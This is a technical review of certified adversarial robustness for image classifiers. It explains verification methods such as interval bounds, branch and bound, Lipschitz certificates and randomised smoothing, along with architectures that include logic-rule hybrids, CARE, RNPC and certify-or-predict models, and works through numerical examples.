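# Robust model architectures for certified robustness: hybrid models, binarised networks, additive networks and pruning

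## Certified robustness and why the architecture matters

An attacker can make an accurate neural network assign an image to the wrong class, often with high confidence, by making small, carefully chosen changes to the pixel values that a person would not notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of those supported only by experiments. Certified robustness instead requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation of a given input within a stated limit changes the classifier's answer.

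*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses "certification" as safety engineers do, to mean a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements, as with aircraft and road vehicles. A robustness certificate is much narrower. It concerns one model, one input and one kind of perturbation, and could at most be one piece of evidence for such an assurance.

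Most research on certificates focuses on improving the proof or the training, but a smaller body of work changes the model itself. Hybrid models combine a network with logical rules or a second classifier. Binarised networks restrict weights and activations to two values. Additive networks build each class score as a sum of terms that each depend on one feature or one small part of the input. Pruning removes weights or whole channels from a trained network. Such changes may make the model more robust, or they may only make its existing robustness easier to prove, and the published numbers often do not separate these two effects.

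### Perturbations, margins and proofs

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a score f(x, c) for every class c. It predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation set around an input x₀ contains every x within distance ε of x₀, where ε is the perturbation radius and the distance is measured in a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others, so in two dimensions the set is a square. Under the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, the set is a disc. Papers on images usually state an ℓ∞ radius in brightness levels. For example, ε = 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

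The margin at x is the score of the correct class y minus the score of a rival class k, f(x, y) − f(x, k). The classifier answers correctly if the margin against every rival is positive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states certification as a minimisation problem: for each rival k, find the smallest margin as x ranges over the perturbation set. The classifier is robust at x₀ if this minimum is positive for every rival, and a certificate is a proof of that robustness.

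The proof only needs to establish a positive lower bound on the minimum margin. If the true minimum is 0.4, a method that proves it is at least 0.1 certifies the input. A method that can only prove it is at least −0.2 does not certify the input, even though the classifier is just as robust.

### Standard, attack and certified accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a particular attack searches the perturbation set for an error. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the model's loss and moves it back into the set if it leaves. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified or provable accuracy, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which its robustness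 within ε has been proved.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that attack accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss an adversarial example, and that certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a proof method can fail to certify a robust input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show an adversarial example that an attack missed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A small network still classified a handwritten "eight" correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network classified as a "two".

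The same paper reports results for three ways of training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training uses unmodified images. Adversarial training uses images perturbed by an attack. Certified training minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, computed here using intervals. The figures below are for ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.1, but Gowal and colleagues trained the second and third networks for the larger radius 0.2.

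| Training | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | no useful bound |
| Adversarial | 99.41% | 98.66% | no useful bound |
| Certified (intervals) | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |

The attack alone makes more than a quarter of the ordinary network's answers wrong, and at ε = 0.2 it reduces accuracy to 0.43%. The adversarially trained network withstands the attack on almost every image, but an exact solver with ten minutes per image could prove nothing useful about its robustness. Its true robust accuracy may be close to 98.66%, but nobody has shown this. The two bounds on the third network's robust accuracy are 0.12 percentage points apart, so the true value is known almost exactly. It is slightly lower than the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy appears to be.

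A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the model is fragile, or that the model is robust but the proof was too loose or too slow to show it. When a new architecture raises certified accuracy, attack accuracy helps to show whether the model or the proof has improved. If attack accuracy stays level, the gain probably comes from a tighter or faster proof. If it rises too, the model may have become more robust, unless the architecture only makes the attack less effective.

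### Interval bounds and the unstable neuron

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a model robust at an input. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or shows that a counterexample exists. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum margin and certifies the input if that bound is positive. Otherwise, the input stays undecided.

The incomplete verifier that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Most networks in this literature alternate a linear step, which forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, with a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The linear step is easier to handle if each interval is written as a centre and a radius. The new centre is the weighted sum of the old centres plus the bias,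 and the new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. In total, this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Suppose a neuron computes z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.05, and its input (0.5, 0.4) can be perturbed within an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.1. At the unperturbed input, z = 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.15. The weights are 1 and −1, so z can change by up to 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 in either direction and lies in the interval [−0.05, 0.35]. Both ends are attainable, since x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5 give −0.05, while x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3 give 0.35. The neuron is unstable because the interval contains both negative and positive values, so the perturbation determines whether the ReLU outputs zero or leaves z unchanged. After the ReLU, the output lies in [0, 0.35]. With ε = 0.07, the interval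 would be [0.01, 0.29], and the neuron would be stable because the ReLU leaves every value in that range unchanged.

The interval is exact for one neuron, but the bounds become loose when later layers combine neurons that depend on the same inputs. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of this neuron, with outputs a and b, and computes its margin as 0.1 + a − b. Since a and b are always equal, the margin is 0.1 for every input, and no perturbation can change the prediction. Interval propagation, however, lets a and b vary independently within [0, 0.35]. Its lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.1 + 0 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the proof fails because this bound is negative.

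In a deep network such losses accumulate, and after ordinary training the final intervals are usually useless. Training a network for interval bounds can adapt it to the method, so that little is lost. Gowal and colleagues compared interval bounds with an exact solver on networks they had trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, intervals certified 31.56% of the test images at ε = 8/255 and the exact solver certified 32.04%. At ε = 2/255 the gap was wider, 44.12% against 50.02%.

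### Complete verifiers and the cost of branching

A complete verifier can settle the two-copy example by splitting it into cases. If z is negative, both outputs are zero and the margin is 0.1. If z is positive, both outputs equal z and cancel, so the margin is again 0.1. Within each case the ReLUs are linear, so linear programming can find the exact minimum. Branch and bound is based on this idea. The verifier first computes a bound that is quick to obtain, and where that is inconclusive, it picks an unstable neuron, treats its active and inactive cases separately, and repeats.

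Stable neurons need no split. The number of cases can double with every unstable one, and the general problem is NP-complete. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, to be much easier to verify than a network with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. They also found that sparse weights matter, because the solver then has fewer variables to handle. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their verifier proved an adversarially trained network robust on 19% of images. After they had added a penalty on large weights during training and deleted the smallest weights, it proved 89.13%, while standard accuracy moved only from 99.17% to 98.99%. The 19% comes from just 100 images with a one-hour limit each, against the full test set of 10,000 images and a limit of 120 seconds for the sparser network. That makes the comparison rough, but it is hardly biased in favour of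 sparsity. The original network's average solving time of 2,970 seconds suggests that nearly all the unproved images had run into the time limit. The verifier had not found them vulnerable, so much of the improvement plausibly lies in provability. (Removing a weight also shrinks a neuron's interval, which is one way in which pruning can make neurons stable.)

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but researchers now give them harder problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools run on graphics processors and combine branch and bound with linear bounds. These bounds enclose each neuron's value between two linear functions of earlier values, rather than two fixed numbers as intervals do, so they preserve some information about shared inputs. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN,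 still left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers undecided after 1,000 seconds each, although all six had undergone certified training.

Two of these classifiers show how undecided cases can complicate a comparison between architectures. Both are convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided because verification timed out. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the narrower network would reach 72.62% and the wider one 74.61%, so the figures do not establish which is more robust.

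Proofs produced by software can also be wrong. Li and colleagues note that some complete verifiers have been unsound under floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could lead them to issue a false certificate. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools produced at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner produced only one.

### Lipschitz certificates and randomised smoothing

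Some certificates use the Lipschitz constant of the whole network instead of following the perturbation neuron by neuron. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network's vector of scores has constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length ε moves that vector by at most Lε, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 Lε. The predicted class therefore cannot change under any perturbation shorter than the margin at the unperturbed input divided by √2 L. Delattre and Cao (2025) take this bound as the starting point of Lipschitz certification in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*.

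A good L is hard to find. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but it can be far too large. Delattre and Cao mention a linear network of 110 layers with a true constant of about 235, for which the product is about 10¹⁰. Designers can avoid this problem by building each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1. The product then cannot exceed 1 either, and the certificate follows directly from the margin. However, this restricts the class of networks, and those that qualify tend to need more data or more parameters. Standard self-attention, the central component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

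Randomised smoothing goes to the opposite extreme and asks nothing of the architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, lets a base classifier label every noisy copy, and answers with the majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class wins a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, the vote cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

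R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. A small shift of the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a few votes.

The exact shares cannot be computed for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the customary settings as 100,000 noisy copies per input and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and the method abstains when it cannot show that the top class holds more than half of the votes. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, while the base network may be as fragile as before.

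In return, the method scales to large images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, with a standard accuracy of 67%. The method is much weaker against ℓ∞ perturbations. The usual conversion from an ℓ2 to an ℓ∞ radius divides by the square root of the number of input coordinates, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about a third of one brightness level.

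### Designing the model around the proof

Each of these methods works well only on models with certain properties, which Li and colleagues set out. Branch and bound is fast on networks with tight linear bounds because it has fewer cases to explore. Lipschitz certificates need a small Lipschitz constant, and smoothing needs a base classifier that stays correct under heavy noise. Ordinary training promotes none of these properties, and a model with one may lack the others. For example, a network trained for smoothing can have many unstable neurons, while one trained for linear bounds may do badly on noisy inputs. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Sidibomma (2026) counts this mismatch between training and verifier among the main weaknesses of incomplete verification and proposes combining several verifiers.

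Certified training can give a network the property that a verifier needs, but it lowers standard accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched the settings of several training methods automatically and found that many published configurations were badly tuned. When they compared the methods over the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, recent advances looked smaller than the original papers had suggested. Similarly, a gain of a few points over a carelessly tuned baseline is weak evidence for a new architecture.

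Training cannot remove every obstacle either, because the proof method limits what a network can express. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that there are one-dimensional datasets of only three points that no ReLU network, however large, can classify with complete interval proofs. Tighter methods help only in part. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that even the most precise bounds that treat neurons one at a time cannot be exact on any ReLU network that expresses certain simple functions of several variables. Li and colleagues cite a more hopeful result, that networks which intervals can analyse are universal approximators. This is consistent with the other two results, because approximating a function arbitrarily closely is a weaker requirement than bounding it exactly. Still,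 a designer who wants proofs that are exact and quick to compute may have to give up the standard ReLU network.

In the simplest case, the two-copy example, deleting both neurons leaves the function and its constant margin of 0.1 unchanged but lets intervals prove that margin immediately, so the only gain is in provability. In a less trivial case, described by Li and colleagues, each neuron outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, plus a bias. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change that output by at most ε, and the same holds for a whole network of such neurons, so an input is certified if its margin exceeds 2ε. This design restricts the function as well as making the proof easier, so higher certified accuracy could come from greater robustness, easier proof or both. In the survey's August 2022 ranking, a network of this type had the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10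 at ε = 8/255, with 40.06%.

The survey's future directions, from the same period, included designing architectures around the properties that verification requires, making networks sparse as in model compression, and adding domain knowledge and logical reasoning to the classifier. At the time, joint inference with knowledge rules had been shown to improve only standard accuracy, but Li and colleagues thought it a promising way to improve certified robustness as well.

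## Neural networks combined with logical rules

The sensing-reasoning pipeline uses rules supplied by people to add outside knowledge to a classifier. Its sensing component consists of several neural networks, called sensors, that each estimate the probability of one statement about the input, for example that an image shows a stop sign or that it contains the word "STOP". Its reasoning component combines these probabilities using the rules, such as "an image that contains the word STOP shows a stop sign". If a perturbation misleads one sensor, the rules may allow the others to correct the answer.

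Earlier work found that such rules help against attacks but offered no proofs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provided the first certificates for such a pipeline. Methods for certifying the sensors already existed, so most of the paper concerns the reasoning component.

### Markov logic networks

Yang and colleagues use a Markov logic network for the reasoning. It consists of true-or-false variables and weighted logical rules about them. A possible world assigns true or false to every variable. Its score is the exponential of the summed weights of the rules that hold in it, and its probability is its score divided by the total score of all worlds. A rule of weight w therefore makes a world that satisfies it e^w times as probable as a world that breaks it but satisfies the same other rules. For w = 3 the factor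 is about 20, so exceptions to the rule are unlikely but still possible.

The sensors enter as further weights. If a sensor's output is p, every world in which its variable is true gains the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when p exceeds 0.5. Without any rules, each variable would then be true with exactly the probability p that its sensor had estimated. With rules, the probability that the class variable v is true becomes

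P(v = true) = Z₁ / Z₂,

where Z₁ is the total score of the worlds in which v is true and Z₂ is the total score of all worlds.

### The certificate in two steps

The first step bounds how far an attacker can move each sensor. Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing for this, so a sensor's output g is its average over many noisy copies of the input. Under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most C, the smoothed output stays between

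Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ),

where σ is again the noise level and Φ the standard normal distribution function. Interval bound propagation, or any other method that yields such an interval, would also serve. The second step finds a lower bound on the probability of the correct class when the sensors' outputs can take any values in their intervals. The input counts as certified if that bound exceeds 0.5.

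Suppose the smoothed output of a stop-sign sensor is 0.68 and that of a sensor for the word "STOP" is 0.989. With σ = 0.25 and C = 0.25, an attacker can shift each output by one unit on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The intervals are then about [0.30, 0.93] for the sign and [0.90, 1.00] for the word. The stop-sign sensor alone earns no certificate, since 0.30 is below 0.5. Now add the rule that the word implies the sign, with weight 3, and write s and t for the outputs of the sign and word sensors. Up to a common factor, the four possible worlds have these scores:

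| Word "STOP" | Stop sign | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | holds | (1 − t)(1 − s) |
| false | true | holds | (1 − t)s |
| true | true | holds | ts |
| true | false | broken | t(1 − s)e⁻³ |

The two worlds with a stop sign add up to s, so the probability of a stop sign is

s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − t + te⁻³)).

This expression increases with both s and t, so its minimum is at the lower ends of the two intervals. With s = 0.30 and t = 0.90, the minimum is 0.75, and the input is certified.

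The direction of a rule matters. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon" penalises only the world with a stop sign and no octagon, so it can never raise the probability of a stop sign. With the stop-sign sensor at 0.30 and an octagon sensor at 0.90, a weight of 3 lowers the probability of a stop sign to 0.28. The rule helps reject false stop signs. If an attack on another sign can push the stop-sign sensor up to 0.70 while the octagon sensor stays at or below 0.10, the final probability of a stop sign is at most 0.25.

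### Why the second step is hard

The worst case was easy to find in the example, but it is harder to find when many rules interact. Even evaluating P once requires summing over all possible worlds, about 34 million for 25 variables. This kind of inference is #P-complete in general. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the assignments that make a Boolean formula true, and its hardest members are at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

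Yang and colleagues prove that certifying a general Markov logic network is #P-hard by showing that a fast test for robustness would solve the counting problem. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the total scores of the worlds in which the class variable is false and true, respectively. Adding an extra weight β to every world in which it is true changes the odds of the class from Z₁/Z₀ to e^β Z₁/Z₀. A small change in β has its largest effect on the probability when the odds are even, which happens at β = ln(Z₀/Z₁). Repeated robustness tests can locate this point by binary search, and this value of β gives the ratio of the two sums.

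That result covers the worst rule sets, and a small or simply structured set can still be manageable. The certification algorithm accordingly assumes that some procedure can compute Z₁ and Z₂ for given sensor outputs, and it handles only the search over the intervals. The difficulty there is that a change in one sensor's output moves Z₁ and Z₂ together. The algorithm separates them with the bound

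ln P ≥ min(ln Z₁ + λ·e) − max(ln Z₂ + λ·e′),

where e and e′ are lists of shifts in the sensors' outputs and λ contains one multiplier per sensor. The bound lets the shifts differ between the two terms, which makes the problem easier but loosens the result, and a good choice of λ recovers some of the loss. Any λ gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can cost a certificate but cannot produce a false one.

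Multipliers that are at least 0 or at most −1 make the bound easier to compute. If the shifts are measured in log-odds, the slope of ln Z is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. Each term therefore rises with the shift when the multiplier is at least 0 and falls when it is at most −1. The extremes then lie at the ends of the intervals, so only the endpoints need checking. The program tries many such multipliers, by grid search or at random, and keeps the tightest bound.

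### Results on road signs and financial news

The main experiment uses twelve types of German road sign from the public GTSRB dataset, with 14,880 training and 3,888 test images. Thirteen extra sensors detect attributes such as an octagonal border, for a total of 25 sensors. Some rules link a type of sign to its attributes, and others make pairs of shapes, colours or digits mutually exclusive. The baseline is a single smoothed network without rules. The table gives certified accuracy for each method at the best of three noise levels (0.12, 0.25 and 0.50).

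| ℓ2 radius | Smoothed network alone | Pipeline with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The rules help at every radius, but the gain shrinks from 5.2 points to 0.8. Certifying one image took 5.39 seconds.

Some comparisons at a single noise level show a much larger gap. With σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.50, the baseline certifies nothing and the pipeline certifies 73.2%. Yang and colleagues see this as protection for a defender who has underestimated the attacker. They attribute the baseline's zero to a loose statistical bound. The zero is indeed weak evidence about the network, because smoothing at 99.9% confidence cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ (0.46 here), even if all of the customary 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. With σ = 0.50, the baseline also certifies 73.2% at this radius.

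The pipeline's figure in that comparison should also be read with caution. If the sensors use a similar number of noisy copies, the same limit keeps each sensor's lower bound below 0.5, so the rules must be raising the correct class above the value its own sensor supports. Such rules can raise wrong classes too. The paper's criterion requires only that the lower bound for the correct class exceed 0.5, which guarantees a correct prediction if the class probabilities sum to one, but not if two classes can exceed 0.5 at once. The figures in the table are more reliable because the best noise level was always large enough to avoid the sampling limit.

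Each sensor's certificate holds only with high probability, and the pipeline needs all of them to hold at once. Yang and colleagues therefore make each one stricter. For an overall failure probability of 0.1% with 25 sensors, each sensor's interval may fail with a probability of only about 0.004%. This widens the intervals slightly, since their width grows slowly with the required confidence.

A second experiment extracts share prices and price changes from 4,810 news articles about nine companies. The rules require, for example, that the prices on two consecutive days agree with the reported percentage change. Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify the language models that read the articles, so they assumed a maximum change in each of the models' outputs. With an assumed change of up to 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 94.7% to 100%, and with 0.9 it rose from 38.4% to 58.8%. The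 experiment tests only the reasoning step, and does not establish how much an attacker would have to alter an article to change the outputs by these amounts.

### CARE

Exact reasoning limits the pipeline to modest numbers of variables. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) classifies 50 kinds of animal using 163 yes-or-no statements, which could form about 10⁴⁹ possible worlds, so it replaces the exact calculation with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes values along the edges of a graph. Each statement is a node, and edges connect statements that occur in the same rule, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of edges.

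Training alternates between two steps. In one, the graph network learns to approximate the probabilities that the Markov logic network would assign, treating the statements as independent to keep the task manageable. In the other, the graph network stays fixed while training adjusts the rule weights to fit its outputs. Zhang and colleagues also train the graph network on the true labels, so it learns from data as well as from the rules.

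CARE's certificate is simpler than the earlier pipeline's. CARE applies randomised smoothing to the whole system, from the image to the final answer, as if it were a single classifier. An inaccurate approximation of the logic can therefore reduce accuracy but cannot invalidate the certificate. CARE also needs only one confidence level and does not have to combine sensor intervals.

The largest experiment uses AwA2, a collection of 37,322 animal photographs. The statements cover the 50 animals, 85 attributes such as "furry", and 28 broader groups such as "big cat", and 1,590 rules connect them. Zhang and colleagues certified 500 test images at 99.9% confidence, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 1.00.

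| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| SWEEN (weighted ensemble) | 62.2% | 41.8% | 26.8% |
| SmoothAdv (adversarial training) | 57.2% | 45.4% | 34.0% |
| Consistency (penalty on disagreement under noise) | 54.0% | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| MultiTask (one network with extra labels) | 51.6% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| CARE | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.8% |

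The 25.8-point lead at radius 2.0 is far too large to be due to chance in sampling 500 images. For photographs of this size, however, an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1.3 brightness levels.

CARE's advantage comes mostly from classifying noisy images more accurately, not from a better proof, since every method in the table uses the same kind of certificate. Smoothing converts this higher accuracy under noise into certified accuracy at larger radii. At radius 0, where the figure is just the smoothed classifier's accuracy, CARE already leads Consistency by 33 points. At radius 2.0, CARE retains 71% of its initial accuracy and Consistency retains 67%.

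The gains on other data vary widely. On Word50, which contains images of five-letter words from a list of 50, certified accuracy for words at radius 0.5 rose from 24.8% for the best baseline to 73.6%. For malicious PDF files it rose from 22.6% to 54.5% when the attacker could alter any seven of a file's yes-or-no features. On road signs it rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%, at radius 0.4. The size of the gain probably depends on how much the rules add to what the main network can already recognise. A list of 50 permitted words can correct several misread letters, but a separate octagon detector adds less to a network that already recognises most road signs.

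### Extra labels, extra networks and false rules

Attribute sensors need attribute labels, which an ordinary classifier does not have. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues include the MultiTask baseline, a single network that learns the extra labels alongside the animal classes. At σ = 1.00 and radius 2.0, it scores 11.2 points higher than ordinary training on noisy images but 27.8 points lower than CARE. The AwA2 labels also took less work than labelling each picture individually, because they come from a table that lists the attributes of each animal, so every picture of a fox has the same ones.

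CARE also uses far more computation than MultiTask. Its main sensor and 85 attribute sensors are separate ResNet-50 networks (a standard image classifier with 50 layers), so one certificate with 10,000 noisy copies takes at least 860,000 network evaluations. Zhang and colleagues argue that extra models without knowledge help little. The SWEEN ensemble's result supports this, since it gains only four points over ordinary noisy training at radius 2.0. But the SWEEN networks all perform the same task, and MultiTask uses the attribute labels with only one network. Neither baseline combines many attribute networks with a trained component that takes all their outputs as input.

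A fairer test of the rules would give the same sensor outputs to a simple classifier without the rules. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test, with a linear classifier in place of the graph network, but reported it in an appendix instead of the main comparison. The main results are strong evidence that the whole system works, but much weaker evidence that logical reasoning is the cause.

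The rules must also be true of the images the system will process. Suppose the two sensors from the worked example gave the same outputs for a sign that reads "BUS STOP". The calculation would again prove that the probability of a stop sign stays above 0.75, and the answer would be wrong throughout the perturbation set. The certificate would still be valid, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable. Lowering a rule's weight reduces the harm if the rule is false, but also reduces the benefit if it is true. Yang and colleagues set the weights by hand, while CARE learns them.

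Benchmarks can hide this drawback. AwA2 assigns attributes by species, so the rule that a fox has the listed fox attributes holds for every labelled picture, even one of a fox with an unusual coat. Many tasks also have no natural rules. Yang and colleagues had to construct rules by hand for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the standard test sets for most other architectures in this literature.

### One perturbation reaches every sensor

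Zhang and colleagues' intuition is that rules should help because, to change the final answer, an attacker has to fool several sensors and keep their false outputs consistent with the rules. However, a single perturbation reaches every sensor because they all receive the same image. On AwA2, the sensors also have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, so a change that fools one may well fool others.

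Both kinds of certificate allow for this. Yang and colleagues assume that every sensor can be at the worst end of its interval at once. In the worked example, if the smoothed output for the word "STOP" were also 0.68, its lower end would also fall to 0.30, and the lower bound for the stop sign would drop from 0.75 to 0.37. The assumption is usually too pessimistic, because the perturbation that most reduces one sensor's output is unlikely to be the one that most reduces another's. Treating the sensors separately loses information, as interval bound propagation does when two neurons share an input. CARE avoids this loss by smoothing the system as a whole.

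Later designs replace the Markov logic network with a probabilistic circuit, a model of a joint probability distribution whose structure makes exact inference fast. *COLEP* uses such circuits, outputs a set of candidate labels, and certifies a bound on how often the set contains the correct label under ℓ2 perturbations.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) examines where a neural probabilistic circuit remains vulnerable. In this model, a neural network estimates the probabilities of attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. To make a prediction, the model averages these class probabilities, weighting each by how probable its combination of attributes is for the given image.

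Their theorem bounds the largest change that an attacker can cause in the predicted class probabilities, averaged over inputs. It assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. The change is then at most the largest change in the probabilities of the attribute combinations, which is at most the sum of the largest changes for the individual attributes. Because the circuit receives no pixels and stays fixed during the attack, the attacker can act only through the attribute network. Averaging with fixed class probabilities cannot magnify the changes made there.

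Chen and Zhao conclude that the model's robustness depends only on the attribute network. The theorem gives an upper bound that does not involve the circuit, but the true change can still depend on the circuit. For example, a circuit that ignored the attributes would be perfectly robust, though useless. The bound also becomes looser as attributes are added, because each adds a term to the sum.

The theorem does not hold for Markov logic networks, which can magnify a change in their inputs. In the stop-sign example with s = 0.30, lowering the sensor output t from 1.00 to 0.90 reduces the probability of a stop sign by 0.15, from 0.90 to 0.75.

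Chen and Zhao reduce the remaining vulnerability by changing how the model combines the two parts, without retraining either. Suppose a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash, and an attack makes the network mistake the colour for blue. The original model gives most of the weight to "blue, circle, slash", a combination that may lend little support to any class. The revised model, RNPC, assigns that weight to the class whose usual attributes are closest, which is still "no entry".

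This works like an error-correcting code. If the usual attribute combinations of any two classes differ in at least d attributes, RNPC can tolerate errors in up to (d − 1)/2 attributes, rounded down. Chen and Zhao also prove a smaller upper bound on the change in RNPC's predictions, assuming in addition that the attribute network is randomised in a way that limits how much its outputs can shift. Comparing two upper bounds does not show how much more robust the model is. In experiments, RNPC withstood three types of attack better than other models that classify through attributes, but these results measure accuracy under attack and do not certify robustness.

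The correction somewhat reduces accuracy on unperturbed images, and it requires classes that differ in several attributes. If two speed-limit signs have the same shape and colour and differ only in the number, then d = 1 and RNPC can correct no errors. Since d is the minimum over all pairs of classes, one such pair removes the protection for every other sign too.

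## A certified model paired with a more accurate one

For the many tasks that have no useful logical rules, a hybrid can combine two ordinary classifiers instead. Certified training produces networks that a verifier can handle, but it usually lowers standard accuracy considerably. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) proposed an architecture that limits this loss to some inputs. It contains a small network with certified training and a large, accurate network without it. A selector sends each input to one of the two.

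### The selector and its training

The small network is the certification network and the large one is the core network. If the selector's output s(x) is 1 for the certification network and 0 for the core network, the prediction is

F(x) = s(x) · F_certify(x) + (1 − s(x)) · F_core(x).

Since s(x) is always 0 or 1, the formula picks one network's answer and never averages the two.

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes the two selectors of the 2021 architecture. One is a separate network with two outputs, which learns to predict how difficult an input will be to certify. The other uses the entropy of the certification network's class probabilities, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is low when the network is confident. An input with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, while one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03. With a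 threshold of 0.4, the first would go to the certification network and the second to the core network.

The instructions for the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, suggest training the core and certification networks first. The core network gets adversarial training, and the certification network gets certified training, using either interval bounds or COLT, a method that also attacks the network's intermediate layers. The selection network then starts from the certification network's weights, which already suit the verifier, and is trained for its own task. In the entropy version, the certification network instead gets another round of training with an entropy term in its loss. A developer can use an existing classifier as the core network without changing it and add the other two parts.

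### What the certificate must cover

For an image x₀ with correct class y, the certificate normally consists of two proofs:

- s(x) = 1 for every x within ε of x₀;
- F_certify(x) = y for every x within ε of x₀.

The second proof doesn't guarantee the combined model's answer without the first. If the certification network provably answers "cat" everywhere in the perturbation set, but a small change raises its entropy above the threshold, the changed image goes to the core network. An attacker then only needs a change that also makes the core network answer "dog".

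In principle, the selector may switch to the core network if that network provably predicts y for every input in the perturbation set that the selector could send to it. The published code tries to prove this by default, but its instructions recommend turning the check off. The core networks are usually too large to verify and had no certified training. In practice, the selector must therefore provably choose the certification network for every input in the perturbation set.

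For a selection network, this is an ordinary verification problem with two classes. For an entropy selector, the verifier needs an upper bound on the entropy, which can be derived simply from a lower bound on the winning class's probability. If there are ten classes and this probability never falls below 0.95, the entropy is highest when the other nine share the remaining 0.05 equally, which gives 0.31. This is below the threshold of 0.4, so the same lower bound proves both the selection and the class.

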